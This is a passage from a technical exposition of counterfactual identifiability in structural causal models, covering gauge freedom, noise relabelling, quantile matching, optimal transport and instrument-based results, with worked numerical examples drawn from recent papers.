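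Recording more of the outcome can make a mechanism injective. Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues test their method on ellipses, where the noise consists of the two half-axes a and b, the parent is an angle x, and the outcome is a point on the ellipse. If we write the point as (a cos x, b sin x), we can solve for a = 4 and b = 2 from the point (2, 1.73) at 60°, then compute the point at any other angle. The horizontal coordinate alone would leave b unknown. At 90°, even both coordinates leave a unknown, because the horizontal one is 0 whatever a is.

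### Measurement error blurs the map

Suppose the true map is T(y) = 1 + 2y, the reference outcomes have variance 4, and every measurement adds an independent error with mean 0 and variance 1. Errors in the second outcome scatter the points around the map but don't change their average height. Errors in the reference outcome also flatten the fitted line, so the least-squares line through many pairs has a slope of about 2 × 4/(4 + 1) = 1.6 instead of 2.

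We can correct this by rerunning cases with nothing changed. Two measurements of the same outcome differ only through their errors, and the variance of the difference is 2, so each error has variance 1. The measured reference outcomes have variance 5, so the true ones have variance 4, and multiplying 1.6 by 5/4 gives the correct slope of 2. Averaging four measurements of each reference outcome would raise the uncorrected slope to about 1.88.

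A curved map is harder to recover because the average of the second outcomes at each measured reference outcome mixes the values of T at several true reference outcomes. A sharp corner, like a ReLU's, therefore looks rounded. Measurement error can also make an injective mechanism look many-to-one, because cases with the same measured reference outcome can then have different second outcomes. If those second outcomes vary more than the errors seen in unchanged reruns can explain, the mechanism probably gives the same reference outcome for noise values that lead to different second outcomes.

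A small error in the reference outcome can cause a large error in the prediction when the map between them is steep. If the outcome is U/100 at the reference setting and U at another, the mechanism is injective at both, but an error of 0.01 in the reference outcome becomes an error of 1 in the prediction. Rounding the reference outcome to two decimal places can change the prediction by up to 0.5. A reference setting is therefore better if the outcome there responds strongly to the noise.

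## Gauge freedom: which relabellings of the noise matter

Even when we know every transport map, we can still rename the noise values, as with the farm's plot types. This is harmless if the mechanism changes to match. But if the renaming differs between parent settings, counterfactual answers can change even though every trial result stays the same. In physics, a gauge is a choice of description that doesn't affect any observable prediction, and *Counterfactual World Models* uses the word for these relabellings of the noise.

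### One relabelling for every setting

Take a mechanism Y = f(p, U) and any invertible function g. Rename each noise value u as g(u), and adjust the mechanism to compensate:

Ũ = g(U), f̃(p, ũ) = f(p, g⁻¹(ũ)).

A case with noise u now has the label g(u), and its outcome at any setting p is

f̃(p, g(u)) = f(p, g⁻¹(g(u))) = f(p, u).

This relabelling therefore leaves each case's whole response function unchanged. Trial results depend only on how common each outcome is at each setting, so they stay the same. Passive observations also depend on how the parents got their values, which the relabelling doesn't affect. A counterfactual compares points on one case's response function, so it doesn't change either.

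For example, let Y = X + U and relabel the noise as Ũ = e^U. The mechanism becomes Y = X + log Ũ. If Y was 5 when X was 3, the noise was 2 under the old label and about 7.39 under the new one. Both versions predict that Y would have been 6 if X had been 4.

Relabelling U as Ũ changes the distribution of the noise, so if U is normal, Ũ is not. Saying that a mechanism's noise is normal therefore means little, because we could relabel any continuous one-dimensional noise to make it normal. Whether the formula looks additive also depends on the labels, but under both labellings, raising X by 1 raises every case's outcome by 1.

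Chen and Du extend this idea to whole models. They call two acyclic models exogenously isomorphic if the models share a causal order, in which causes come before their effects, and meet three conditions:

1. Each variable has its own invertible map from its noise in one model to its noise in the other.
2. Together, these maps turn the joint noise distribution of one model into that of the other.
3. At every parent setting, matching noise values give the same outcome, except perhaps for noise values that have probability zero.

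They prove that exogenously isomorphic models agree on every counterfactual. The proof compares one case with its match in the other model, going through the variables in causal order. The first variable has no parents, so matching noise gives it the same value in both models. Each later variable has the same parent values and matching noise, so it also has the same value. An intervention sets a variable to the same constant in both models, so the two cases agree in every world, however many we compare. Since the noise distributions also match, the two models give the same joint distribution of outcomes across worlds. The proof doesn't require injective mechanisms or independent noise terms.

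The first condition rules out mixing the noise of different variables. Suppose X = U_X and Y = U_Y, so X has no effect on Y. If we relabel the noise of Y as Ũ_Y = U_X + U_Y, we can write Y = Ũ_Y − X. This gives the same values of X and Y as long as nobody intervenes. But in the new model, intervening to raise X by 1 lowers Y by 1, an effect that the original model doesn't have.

### A relabelling that changes with the setting

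Now leave the noise distribution alone, but shuffle the noise values before they enter the mechanism, in a way that can differ from one setting to another:

f̃(p, u) = f(p, G_p(u)).

Each G_p is invertible and preserves the noise distribution, so G_p(U) has the same distribution as U. The outcomes at each setting therefore keep their distribution, and no trial can detect the change. To predict a case's outcome at p′ from its outcome at p, however, we must undo one shuffle and apply the other. For bijective mechanisms, the counterfactual transport becomes

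f(p′, ·) ∘ G_p′ ∘ G_p⁻¹ ∘ f(p, ·)⁻¹.

*Counterfactual World Models* derives this formula and notes that the two middle terms cancel if the shuffle is the same at every setting. In the earlier example with uniform noise, replacing U by 1 − U under only one action turned a counterfactual outcome of 0.9 into 0.1. Replacing it under both actions leaves the outcome at 0.9.

Bijective mechanisms that have the same noise distribution and fit the same trials differ only by these shuffles. If f and f̃ are two such mechanisms, the shuffle relating them is G_p = f(p, ·)⁻¹ ∘ f̃(p, ·), which maps each noise value to the one that produces the same outcome in f as the original value does in f̃. G_p preserves the noise distribution because both mechanisms produce the same distribution of outcomes.

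Any continuous noise distribution allows such shuffles. There are more exceptions among discrete distributions than the one *Counterfactual World Models* gives, which is noise with only one possible value. For example, if the noise has three values with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, no shuffle can swap them without changing the distribution. If we also know that the mechanism is injective at every setting, unpaired trials are enough to match outcomes across settings, because the outcome that occurs in 30% of cases at one setting must come from the same noise value as the outcome that occurs in 30% of cases at another.

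### Rotating the noise

A rotation gives a shuffle that varies smoothly with the parent X. Let U = (U₁, U₂) be two independent standard normal variables, and let the outcome Y also have two coordinates. In model A, Y = U, so X has no effect. In model B, Y is U rotated anticlockwise about the origin by 90X degrees.

The density of U at a point (u₁, u₂) is

(1/2π) exp(−(u₁² + u₂²)/2).

It depends only on the point's distance from the origin, which a rotation doesn't change. Both models therefore give the same cloud of outcomes at every value of X, and the average effect of changing X is zero in both. But they disagree about individual cases. This is what happens to a case whose outcome at X = 0 is (1, 0):

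| X | Outcome in model A | Outcome in model B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| 0.5 | (1, 0) | (0.71, 0.71) |
| 1 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| 2 | (1, 0) | (−1, 0) |
| 4 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |

One shared-noise pair at X = 0 and X = 1 is enough to tell the models apart if we can measure the outcomes exactly. The two outcomes are identical in model A, but in model B they are a quarter turn apart, with a mean squared distance of 4.

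The choice of settings for X limits what the pairs can identify. Pairs at X = 0 and X = 4 can't distinguish the models, because model B rotates the noise through a full turn between those settings. Pairs at X = 0 and X = 1 can't determine how fast the noise rotates, because a rotation of 450° per unit of X would give the same pairs as one of 90°. The two rates give different results at X = 0.5, where 450° per unit sends (1, 0) to (−0.71, −0.71) and 90° per unit sends it to (0.71, 0.71).

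### When two mechanisms are equivalent

Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues call two bijective mechanisms equivalent if a single invertible function g relates their noise at every parent setting. They show that two such mechanisms give the same counterfactuals exactly when they are equivalent.

We have already seen that a common relabelling leaves the counterfactuals unchanged. For the other direction, suppose that f and f̃ have the same transport T_p from a reference setting p₀ to every other setting p. Match the noise values that produce the same outcome at p₀:

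g = f̃(p₀, ·)⁻¹ ∘ f(p₀, ·).

Then, at any other setting,

f̃(p, g(u)) = T_p(f̃(p₀, g(u))) = T_p(f(p₀, u)) = f(p, u).

So the same g works everywhere. Chen and Du prove the corresponding result for whole models. Two bijective models with the same causal order and observational distribution are exogenously isomorphic exactly when, for each variable, one relabelling of its noise works for all its parent settings.

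Without bijectivity, two models can imply the same counterfactuals without being exogenously isomorphic. The farm's model has four noise values, but splitting type 1 into the clay and sandy plots gives it five. No invertible map can match the two versions, although both give the same answer to every question about yields. This cannot happen with bijective mechanisms, because different noise values always give different outcomes.

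Which details are redundant depends on what we record. Suppose we record only the first coordinate of the outcome in model B:

Y₁ = U₁ cos(90°X) − U₂ sin(90°X).

Rotating clockwise instead would change the minus sign to a plus. Relabelling U₂ as −U₂ at every setting would undo that change, so the direction of rotation makes no difference to any counterfactual about Y₁. The direction does matter if we record both coordinates, because (1, 0) moves to (0, 1) under the anticlockwise rotation and to (0, −1) under the clockwise one.

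### The impossibility result for multidimensional noise

Nasr-Esfahany and Kıcıman (2023), in *Counterfactual (Non-)identifiability of Learned SCMs*, use rotations to prove a general impossibility result. They start with any mechanism whose noise has two dimensions. We can relabel this noise to have a standard normal distribution, as in the rotation example. They then divide the parent's possible values into two sets, A and B, and construct a rival mechanism that is the same as the original when the parent's value is in A, but rotates the noise before applying the original when the value is in B.

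Both mechanisms fit the data equally well, even with unlimited data, a known causal graph and no hidden common causes. But they generally imply different outcomes that a case observed in A would have had in B. The exception is a mechanism that gives the same outcomes however the noise is rotated. Only the noise's distance from the origin then matters, so one noise dimension would have been enough.

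If one-dimensional noise has a continuous, positive density on an interval, the only continuous relabellings that preserve its distribution are the identity and the one that reverses the order of its quantiles. Requiring the outcome to increase with the noise at every setting rules out the reversal. In two dimensions we can rotate the noise by any angle, and no equally simple ordering would exclude all these rotations.

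How much this matters depends on the mechanism, and Nasr-Esfahany and Kıcıman propose a way to measure it. They train one model on the data, then train a second to fit the data equally well while making its counterfactuals as different as possible from the first model's. In an example with one noise dimension, where the counterfactuals are in theory identifiable, the second model's fit got worse as soon as they pushed its counterfactuals away from the first model's.

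In an example with two noise dimensions, the second model still fitted well when its mean squared disagreement with the first was around 1. Changing the parent in that example also changed the outcome by a mean square of about 1, so the first model's answers could be as far off as if it had assumed that the outcome would never change. A large disagreement is good evidence that the data leave the answer open, but a small one is weaker evidence that they settle it, because the training may have missed a model that fits well and disagrees more.

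The impossibility result applies to unrestricted mechanisms and noise with one fixed distribution. Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues prove that multidimensional noise can be manageable if its distribution varies between known groups of cases. Suppose three groups have normal noise centred on (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), and group membership affects the outcome only through the noise. Rotating the noise about the origin would leave the first group's outcome distribution unchanged but alter those of the other two. Flipping the sign of the second coordinate would alter only the third group's outcome distribution.

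No shuffle can hide from all three groups. At a given noise value u, the density in the second group divided by the density in the first is

exp(u₁ − ½).

A smooth, invertible mechanism rescales both densities by the same factor, so their ratio is the same when computed from the outcomes. We can therefore recover u₁ from this ratio and u₂ from the ratio for the third group. We can then match outcomes across settings by finding those with the same pair of ratios.

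The general theorem requires at least one more group than the noise has dimensions, a noise distribution that differs enough between groups, and a parent that is independent of the noise within each group. In the ellipse task, a method built on this theorem had an average error of 1%, while two baselines that ignored the causal structure didn't produce ellipses.

### The freedom that each kind of data leaves

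The table assumes unlimited data and, for pairs, that they cover every setting and every outcome that can occur.

| Data | Relabellings that the data can't detect | Questions left open |
|---|---|---|
| Unpaired interventions | A different one at each setting, if it preserves the distribution of outcomes there | Most questions about the same case at two or more settings |
| Shared-noise pairs, with a mechanism that is injective at a common reference setting | The same one at every setting | None about outcomes; only the names of the noise values |
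| Shared-noise pairs without injectivity | A different one at each setting, if it preserves the joint distribution for every two settings | Some questions about the same case at three or more settings |

The three-coin example illustrates the last row. In model A, the noise consists of three fair coins, c₀, c₁ and c₂, and the outcome at each setting is one of them. Suppose that, at the third setting only, we replace the triple (c₀, c₁, c₂) by (c₀, c₂, c₀ xor c₁) before applying the mechanism. This rearranges the eight equally likely triples and changes the third outcome from c₂ to c₀ xor c₁, giving model B. The two models therefore differ by a shuffle of the noise at one setting, but every pair of outcomes has the same joint distribution in both.

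If the mechanism is injective at the reference setting, each reference outcome comes from only one noise value. Shuffling the noise at another setting would then either pair some reference outcomes with different outcomes, which would be detectable from the pairs, or leave every outcome unchanged.

### Fixing the gauge

We can remove the harmless freedom by agreeing on a rule for naming the noise. If the mechanism is injective at p₀, one such rule is to label each case with its outcome there:

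Ũ = f(p₀, U).

The mechanism then returns the label at the reference setting. At any other setting p, it is the transport T_p, which we can measure from shared-noise pairs.

In the earlier mechanism Y = XZ + U_Y(1 + X) with Z clamped at 1, a case with u_Y = 0.5 has the label 0.5 if the reference setting is X = 0, and the mechanism at X = 1 is 1 + 2ũ. If the reference setting is X = 1 instead, the same case has the label 2, and the mechanism at X = 0 is (ũ − 1)/2. Both choices give the same counterfactuals, which for this case are Y = 0.5 at X = 0 and Y = 2 at X = 1.

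Once we choose a reference setting, equivalent mechanisms have the same formula. With X = 0 as the reference, both Y = X + U and Y = X + log Ũ become Y = X plus the outcome at X = 0. The two models in the rotation example still have different formulas, because they imply different outcomes for individual cases.

Many generative models fix only the distribution of the noise, for example by always starting from standard normal noise. This doesn't settle the gauge, because rotating standard normal noise or changing its sign leaves its distribution the same. We could also do this at some settings and not at others, so the harmful freedom remains. The section on assumptions that can replace paired data discusses rules that choose a transport by monotonicity or by minimising a cost.

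If no setting is injective, we can label each case by its whole response function, as Wang and colleagues do. Clay and sandy plots of type 1 then get the same label, which removes the redundant detail. Two models of the yield that agree on all its counterfactuals have the same distribution of response functions.

### Canonical representations of Markovian models

*Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models* builds this second rule into a general framework. Its models are Markovian, meaning they are acyclic and the noise terms of different variables are independent. For each variable, the framework puts a probability distribution directly on the response functions. When the parent is continuous, such as a drug dose, each response function is a curve, and sampling a case means sampling a whole curve.

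The paper illustrates this with an invented trial in which patients receive a dose t between 0 and 10. Their health scores at each dose are normally distributed with an average of 10 sin(πt/14) and a standard deviation of 1. The average is about 7.8 at a dose of 4 and 9.7 at a dose of 6. Alice took a dose of 4 and scored 5, about 2.8 below the average for that dose. What would she have scored at a dose of 6?

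Three models that fit the trial equally well give different answers:

| How Alice's deviation from the average carries over | Her score at a dose of 6 |
|---|---|
| It stays the same at every dose | 6.9 |
| It changes sign above a dose of 5 | 12.6 |
| It varies smoothly and randomly with the dose | About 8.0 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.8 |

In the third model, the curves come from a Gaussian process, so a case's scores at any set of doses are jointly normal. The correlation between scores at two doses falls as the doses get further apart, and for doses of 4 and 6 it is exp(−½), or about 0.61. Under this model, then, about 61% of Alice's deviation remains at the new dose on average.

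The paper separates the trial's results from the choice of coupling in three steps, which also work for outcomes that are not normally distributed.

1. For each parent setting, find the increasing function that turns a standard normal variable into the distribution of outcomes at that setting. These functions depend only on the separate distributions, which a trial can measure.
2. Choose a random curve whose value at every setting has a standard normal distribution. This choice determines how a case's outcomes at different settings go together.
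3. Apply the functions from step 1 to the curve.

Changing only the coupling is harder with an ordinary structural equation, because a small change to the formula often changes the predicted trial results too. In the drug example, multiplying the average by a constant changes those results, but each patient still has the same rank among all patients at every dose.

Labelling cases by a reference outcome lets us read the mechanism from shared-noise pairs, but only if that outcome determines the rest of the response function. A canonical representation also covers models like Alice's third, where the score at one dose leaves the others uncertain. For patients, though, the random curve remains an assumption. If we could rerun the cases, we could estimate the correlation between the scores at any two doses. For a Gaussian process, the averages and these correlations would determine the whole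 distribution of curves. But we could not confirm from pairs alone that the process is Gaussian, because no pair includes three doses.

In a model with several variables, the analyst can't couple the worlds arbitrarily. For instance, if an intervention leaves all the parents of a variable unchanged, that variable must also keep its value, because its noise and mechanism are the same. In this framework, the analyst satisfies such constraints by choosing a separate distribution of response functions for each variable and combining them along the causal graph. This requires the noise terms to be independent. If the same soil affects both weeds and yield, the analyst needs the joint distribution of their response functions, because a plot's response for weeds then carries information about its response for yield.

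## Assumptions that can replace paired data

If we can't rerun a case, a trial still gives the distribution of outcomes at each setting, but we have to assume how a case's outcomes at different settings are coupled. For a single numerical outcome, the usual assumption is that the outcome increases with the noise value at every setting.

### Matching quantiles

Suppose the mechanism f(x, u) is strictly increasing in the noise at every setting x, and the noise is independent of the setting. A case with noise u yields y₀ = f(0, u) at x = 0 and y₁ = f(1, u) at x = 1. The cases that yield at most y₀ at x = 0 are exactly those with noise of at most u, and the same cases yield at most y₁ at x = 1. If F₀ and F₁ give the share of outcomes at or below each value, then

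F₀(y₀) = P(U ≤ u) = F₁(y₁), so y₁ = F₁⁻¹(F₀(y₀)).

Every case therefore keeps its rank. This rule is known as quantile matching, and it needs only the two distributions that a trial measures.

Let Y be normal with mean 0 and variance 1 at x = 0, and normal with mean 3 and variance 4 at x = 1. An outcome of 1 at x = 0 is one standard deviation above the mean, so under the increasing coupling its counterfactual at x = 1 is 3 + 2 = 5. If the mechanism instead increases in the noise at x = 0 and decreases in it at x = 1, the counterfactual is one standard deviation below the mean, at 3 − 2 = 1.

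The average effect is 3 under both the increasing and the decreasing coupling. The effect for a single case is 3 + y₀ under the increasing coupling, with a standard deviation of 1 across cases, and 3 − 3y₀ under the decreasing one, with a standard deviation of 3. Quantile matching thus amounts to assuming that the effect varies between cases as little as the trial data allow.

Either direction works, as long as it is the same at every setting. The earlier example with U and 1 − U showed that reversing the noise at only one setting changes the counterfactuals, while reversing it at every setting does not.

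The noise must be independent of the parents because the derivation uses the same P(U ≤ u) at both settings. Suppose X has no effect, so that Y = U, but the noise has mean 0 and variance 1 in cases with x = 0, and mean 3 and variance 4 in cases with x = 1. The records look the same as before. For a case with x = 0 and an outcome of 2, quantile matching would predict 7 at x = 1, although the outcome would have stayed at 2. Randomised interventions prevent this error because they make the setting independent of the noise. Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues prove that independence and a constant direction together identify every counterfactual for a scalar outcome.

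No trial with continuous outcomes can refute the assumption of a constant direction, because the mechanism F_x⁻¹(U) with uniform U is increasing in the noise at every setting and reproduces any outcome distributions the trial could yield. In the farm example, the increasing coupling sets t to 0, which implies that fertiliser harms no weeded plot, when it actually harms 30% of them.

A few pairs can refute the assumption that cases keep the same rank order at both settings. Two cases that swap ranks are enough, such as a plot that falls from 6 sacks to 4 and another that rises from 4 to 8. If the outcomes at the two settings were independent and continuous, five pairs would keep the same order with a probability of only 1/120.

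### Outcomes with several coordinates

In this example, the outcome is a plot's grain and straw, both measured in hundreds of kilograms above or below average. Without fertiliser, they are independent standard normal variables. With fertiliser, each is still standard normal, but their correlation is 0.6. One unfertilised plot has a grain score of 1 and a straw score of 0. What would its scores have been with fertiliser?

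Pairs of numbers have no single ranking, so quantile matching needs an order of coordinates. The Knothe–Rosenblatt transport matches the first coordinate by its quantiles, then the second by its quantiles among cases with the same first coordinate, and so on. If grain comes first, the plot's grain score stays at 1. Fertilised plots with that grain score have an average straw score of 0.6, so the plot, whose straw is average, gets a straw score of 0.6. If straw comes first, the plot's straw score stays at 0. Among fertilised plots with that straw score, grain has a standard deviation of 0.8, so the plot, whose grain is one standard deviation above the mean, gets a grain score of 0.8.

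Optimal transport doesn't need an order. Of all the maps that turn one distribution into the other, it selects the one that moves points the least on average, usually measured by squared distance. But this distance depends on the units of measurement.

| Rule | Grain with fertiliser | Straw with fertiliser |
|---|---|---|
| Knothe–Rosenblatt, grain first | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| Knothe–Rosenblatt, straw first | 0.80 | 0.00 |
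| Optimal transport, same unit for both | 0.95 | 0.32 |
| Optimal transport, straw in tens of kilograms | 0.80 | 0.01 |

The last row is converted back to hundreds of kilograms. The smaller unit penalizes changes in straw so heavily that the map leaves straw almost unchanged. All four rules reproduce the trial exactly.

Chen and Du give conditions that justify the first kind of rule. In a triangular monotonic model, each coordinate of the outcome depends only on its own noise and the noise of earlier coordinates. It either always increases or always decreases with its own noise, and the direction can differ between coordinates. Such a model is identified up to exogenous isomorphism, the harmless relabelling from the previous section, if we know the causal order and the observational distribution, the distribution has positive density everywhere, and the noise terms of different variables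 are independent.

Any decreasing directions cancel in the counterfactual transport from one setting to another, so the transport is a triangular map that increases in every coordinate. The Knothe–Rosenblatt transport is the only such map between two distributions with positive density.

An ordering of coordinates has a causal meaning if grain and straw are separate variables and one affects the other, but it is much harder to defend for the pixels of an image. *Counterfactual Identifiability via Dynamic Optimal Transport* (De Sousa Ribeiro, Santhirasekaram and Glocker, 2025) therefore uses optimal transport. It fixes the noise distribution as uniform on a cube and, at each parent setting, takes the map from noise to outcomes that minimises the average squared distance between them. By Brenier's theorem, this map is unique and is the gradient of a convex function. Such gradients generalise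 increasing functions to several dimensions. The paper computes the map as a flow, in which a learned velocity field carries each noise point gradually to its outcome. Running the flow backwards under the actual parents recovers the noise, and running it forwards from that noise under new parents gives the counterfactual.

During training, the method matches batches of noise points with batches of outcomes. De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues point out that each batch must contain only one parent setting. Otherwise the optimal matching sends different parts of the noise to different settings, and the noise is no longer independent of the parents.

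The answer also depends on the noise distribution, and they acknowledge that this choice creates an indeterminacy. In the grain example, two independent standard normal noises give (0.95, 0.32), but if the second noise has a standard deviation of 10, the result is (0.83, 0.06). In several dimensions, unlike in one, composing two monotone maps can also give a map that isn't monotone. They prove in an appendix that the composition is monotone under further conditions, for example if the derivative matrices of the two maps commute.

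Trial data can't refute either kind of transport, because both exist for any two sufficiently regular distributions. In the earlier rotation example, both imply that changing X leaves every outcome unchanged, which a single exact pair would disprove. Pairs can also test an assumed order of coordinates. If grain comes first, two plots with equal grain before fertiliser must have equal grain after it, even if their straw differs.

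### Instruments and recorded confounders

If nobody randomised the parents' values, they may be related to the noise. Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues prove two theorems for this case. The first uses an instrument, a variable that is independent of the outcome's noise and affects the outcome only through the parents.

Suppose a coin flip decides whether each farmer receives a letter recommending fertiliser. Farmers can ignore it, and their decisions may depend on the soil. Let yield be a continuous quantity that increases with the noise, and let q be the share of plots with noise of at most u. These plots consist of the unfertilised ones that yield at most y₀ = f(0, u) and the fertilised ones that yield at most y₁ = f(1, u). Since the letter is independent of the soil,

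P(X = 0, Y ≤ y₀ | letter) + P(X = 1, Y ≤ y₁ | letter) = q,

and the same equation holds for farmers who received no letter. The records give the left-hand side for any y₀ and y₁, so there are two equations for two unknowns. As q rises from 0 to 1, the solutions trace out how outcomes at the two settings correspond.

The theorem covers parents and instruments with finitely many values. Its conditions are:

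- The instrument is independent of the noise.
- The mechanism is strictly monotone in the noise, in the same direction at every setting, and it and its inverse are twice differentiable.
- The joint probabilities vary smoothly with the outcome, and every noise value can occur with every parent setting.
- The instrument has at least as many values as the parent, and it influences the parent strongly at every noise value.

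The last condition requires the determinant of a matrix of probabilities, P(parent setting | noise, instrument value), to be bounded away from zero. With two settings and two instrument values, the determinant is the change in the probability of fertilising that the letter causes. If farmers on some type of soil always ignore the letter, the condition fails for that soil.

With only as many instrument values as parent settings, the data can do little to test the assumptions. A third kind of letter would add a third equation for the same two unknowns, so unpaired data could contradict the assumptions, although we couldn't tell which one was wrong. A shared-noise pair could test one of them directly. If we changed only the letter and held the fertiliser fixed, any change in yield would show that the letter also affects yield by another route.

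The second theorem requires a recorded variable Z that accounts for all of the dependence between the parents and the noise. Z satisfies the backdoor criterion, meaning it blocks every path between the parents and the outcome that enters the parents through an arrow. The theorem also requires a smooth bijective mechanism, but not monotonicity. The noise distribution must differ enough between values of Z, because these differences can reveal the noise, as described in the previous section.

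In the normal example, unpaired data from a second group can replace paired data. Let Y = U at x = 0, and suppose the second group's noise has mean 1 instead of 0. At x = 1, this group's average outcome is 5 under the increasing mechanism 3 + 2U and 1 under the decreasing mechanism 3 − 2U, so the average is enough to choose between them.

Such data can also refute the assumptions behind the backdoor theorem. If the mechanism is a smooth bijection, the ratio of an outcome's densities in two groups depends only on the noise, so within a group this ratio must have the same distribution at every setting. If the distribution differs between settings, either the mechanism isn't a smooth bijection or Z doesn't account for all the confounding.

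De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues extend the instrument result to vectors by adding their optimal-transport assumption. They also prove a result for the front-door criterion, where the parents' influence passes through a recorded intermediate variable. Bijectivity is enough in this setting, as in the backdoor case, if the noise distribution varies sufficiently.

### Ellipses and video streams

Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues tested the backdoor theorem on the ellipses described earlier. They sampled Z, then sampled the two half-axes and an angle from distributions that depend on Z. A model was given one point per ellipse, along with its angle and Z, and had to predict the rest of the ellipse. Their method had a mean absolute percentage error of 1%, compared with 6,607% for a single generative model conditioned on the angle and 6,582% for one conditioned on both the angle and Z. Errors this large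 are possible because percentage error becomes very large when a true coordinate is close to zero.

A flow model without Z had an error of 607% even when the angle was independent of the half-axes, so removing the confounding did not determine the coupling. De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues repeated the task with random angles and reduced the error to 0.76% using optimal transport.

Their theorem can't fully explain this success, because the true mechanism isn't monotone around the whole ellipse. Moving from 60° to 120° turns the point (2, 1.73) into (−2, 1.73) and (1, 1.73) into (−1, 1.73), so the point further right ends up further left. Their flow without optimal transport also reached 2.3% with 50 steps, so something else in the models, perhaps their smoothness, probably helps select the right coupling. They also tested the method on chest X-rays. Nobody knows the true counterfactuals for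 these images, so they could check only properties such as whether undoing an intervention restores the original image, and they warn that good scores on these checks don't establish identification.

Monotonicity is better justified in Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues' second experiment, on video streaming. The client chooses a bitrate for every few seconds of video. The parent is the bitrate, the noise is the unobserved capacity of the slowest link, and the outcome is the client's throughput. At any bitrate, more capacity means more throughput. Engineers often test new algorithms for choosing bitrates by replaying recorded throughput as if the bitrate didn't affect it, which biases the result.

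The true counterfactuals come from a simulator. The table gives each method's mean squared error as a percentage of the error from plain replay, with the standard deviation over ten training runs.

| Data and method | Error | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| Random bitrates, quantile matching | 4.1 ± 2.1% | 28 s |
| Ten algorithms assigned at random, as an instrument | 10.0 ± 0.7% | 127 s |
| The same design, with the earlier method CausalSim | 9.3 ± 1.0% | 1,091 s |
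| Algorithm that uses only the playback buffer, with the buffer as Z | 10.4 ± 7.8% | 37 s |
| Two buffer-based algorithms assigned at random, instrument and backdoor combined | 6.4 ± 2.4% | 49 s |

Every method removed at least about 90% of the error. The methods can't be ranked reliably because the backdoor result varied too much between training runs and most rows use different data. Random bitrates did best, but a video company has to disrupt its own service to collect them. The company may already be comparing algorithms in randomised trials, which would provide the instrument without extra experiments.

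### Two auxiliary environments

The theorems so far assume the causal graph is known. Montagna and Locatello (2026), in *Causal learning with the invariance principle*, recover both the graph and the counterfactuals from three passive datasets, one from a base environment and two from auxiliary environments. They compare this to a natural experiment, such as one state raising its minimum wage while its neighbour doesn't.

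The mechanisms must be the same in all three environments, while the noise distribution of every variable must change. The model is acyclic, each variable has one scalar noise term, and these terms are independent, so there are no hidden common causes. The map from all the noise terms to all the variables is smooth and has a smooth inverse. Montagna and Locatello also assume faithfulness, which rules out independences that arise only from exact cancellation. Finally, the noise shifts in the two auxiliary environments can't be aligned in a way that would hide a causal connection.

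The proof first looks for a sink, a variable that affects no other. Take X = U_X and Y = X + U_Y, with normal noise of mean 0 and these variances:

| Environment | Variance of U_X | Variance of U_Y |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 1 | 1 |
| First auxiliary | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Second auxiliary | 1/4 | 1/2 |

For each auxiliary environment, consider the log density of the base environment minus that of the auxiliary one. As Y changes, the slopes of these two differences are 2u_Y and u_Y, so their ratio is 2 whatever X is. As X changes, the slopes are u_X − 2u_Y and 3u_X − u_Y, and their ratio depends on Y, so the sink is Y rather than X.

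This works in general because the mechanism adds the same stretching term to the log density in every environment, so subtraction removes it. For a sink, taking the ratio also removes the rest of the mechanism's effect and leaves a function of the sink's own noise. That noise is independent of all the other variables. For any variable that isn't a sink, the ratio depends on further noise terms. Removing the sink and repeating the test on the remaining variables gives the causal order.

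The rest of the proof uses quantile matching again. A smooth mechanism with a smooth inverse has a slope in the noise that is never zero. If the possible noise values form one connected region, the slope can't change sign, so each mechanism either always increases or always decreases in its noise. Quantile matching then leaves only a common relabelling of each noise term. The proof needs the environments only to find the causal order, so if experiments have already revealed the order, the other assumptions are enough to identify the counterfactuals.

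In the earlier normal example, a smooth change from U at x = 0 to 3 − 2U at x = 1 could be 3x + (1 − 3x)U. At x = 1/3, every case would yield 1. The increasing alternative, 3x + (1 + x)U, keeps the outcomes spread out at every setting. A trial at x = 1/3 would distinguish the two, but it couldn't rule out a mechanism that reverses abruptly. The argument also fails if x can only be 0 or 1, because the mechanism can then reverse without any intermediate stage.

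Unpaired data can contradict the combined assumptions. We can reconstruct the mechanisms from the base environment and use them to recover the noise in the other two. If the recovered noise terms are dependent in those environments, either a mechanism changed or another assumption failed. A few pairs would directly test whether the direction is constant, as they do for quantile matching.

Montagna and Locatello tested only whether the method recovers the causal order, using synthetic data with 3 to 20 variables and 3,000 observations per environment. The estimated order ruled out about 10% of the true edges with 3 variables and 30% with 20, compared with 50% for a random order. Four established methods that don't use several environments did no better than chance. Using five or seven environments instead of three did not clearly improve the results, as the theory predicts. Whether the method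 gives accurate counterfactuals from finite data remains untested.

### Mechanisms that reverse direction

Tan and colleagues try to avoid assuming a constant direction. Their non-monotone triangular models have a fixed causal order, and each mechanism is bijective in its noise at every parent setting, but its direction may change between settings. To exclude pairs of mechanisms such as sgn(X)·U and U, which fit the same data but give different counterfactuals, they add a condition called context-independent inverse transport. If another model fits the data equally well, the map from one model's noise to the other's must be the same at every parent setting.

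They prove that this is equivalent to exogenous isomorphism, matching noise values in much the same way as in the previous section. The condition therefore assumes most of what one would like to derive. It compares a model with all its rivals, so nobody can check it with unpaired data. Taken literally, it even excludes ordinary monotone mechanisms with continuous noise, because reversing the noise at some settings always produces a rival that fits. The condition therefore needs a separate restriction on which rivals to consider.

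CausalInverter, the learning method of Tan and colleagues, models each mechanism as a shift plus an increasing function of the noise, with that function multiplied by +1 or −1 depending on the parents. The training objective rewards a good fit and penalises transports whose slope varies, so it favours straight lines. If the noise is skewed, this penalty can determine whether the transport is increasing or decreasing. Suppose the outcomes at one setting follow an exponential distribution with mean 1, and those at another follow its mirror image below zero. The increasing coupling is curved and maps an outcome of 2 to about −0.15, while the decreasing one is a straight line and maps 2 to −2. Both fit, but the penalty favours the decreasing one. With symmetric noise both couplings can be straight, and Tan and colleagues don't explain what determines the sign in that case.

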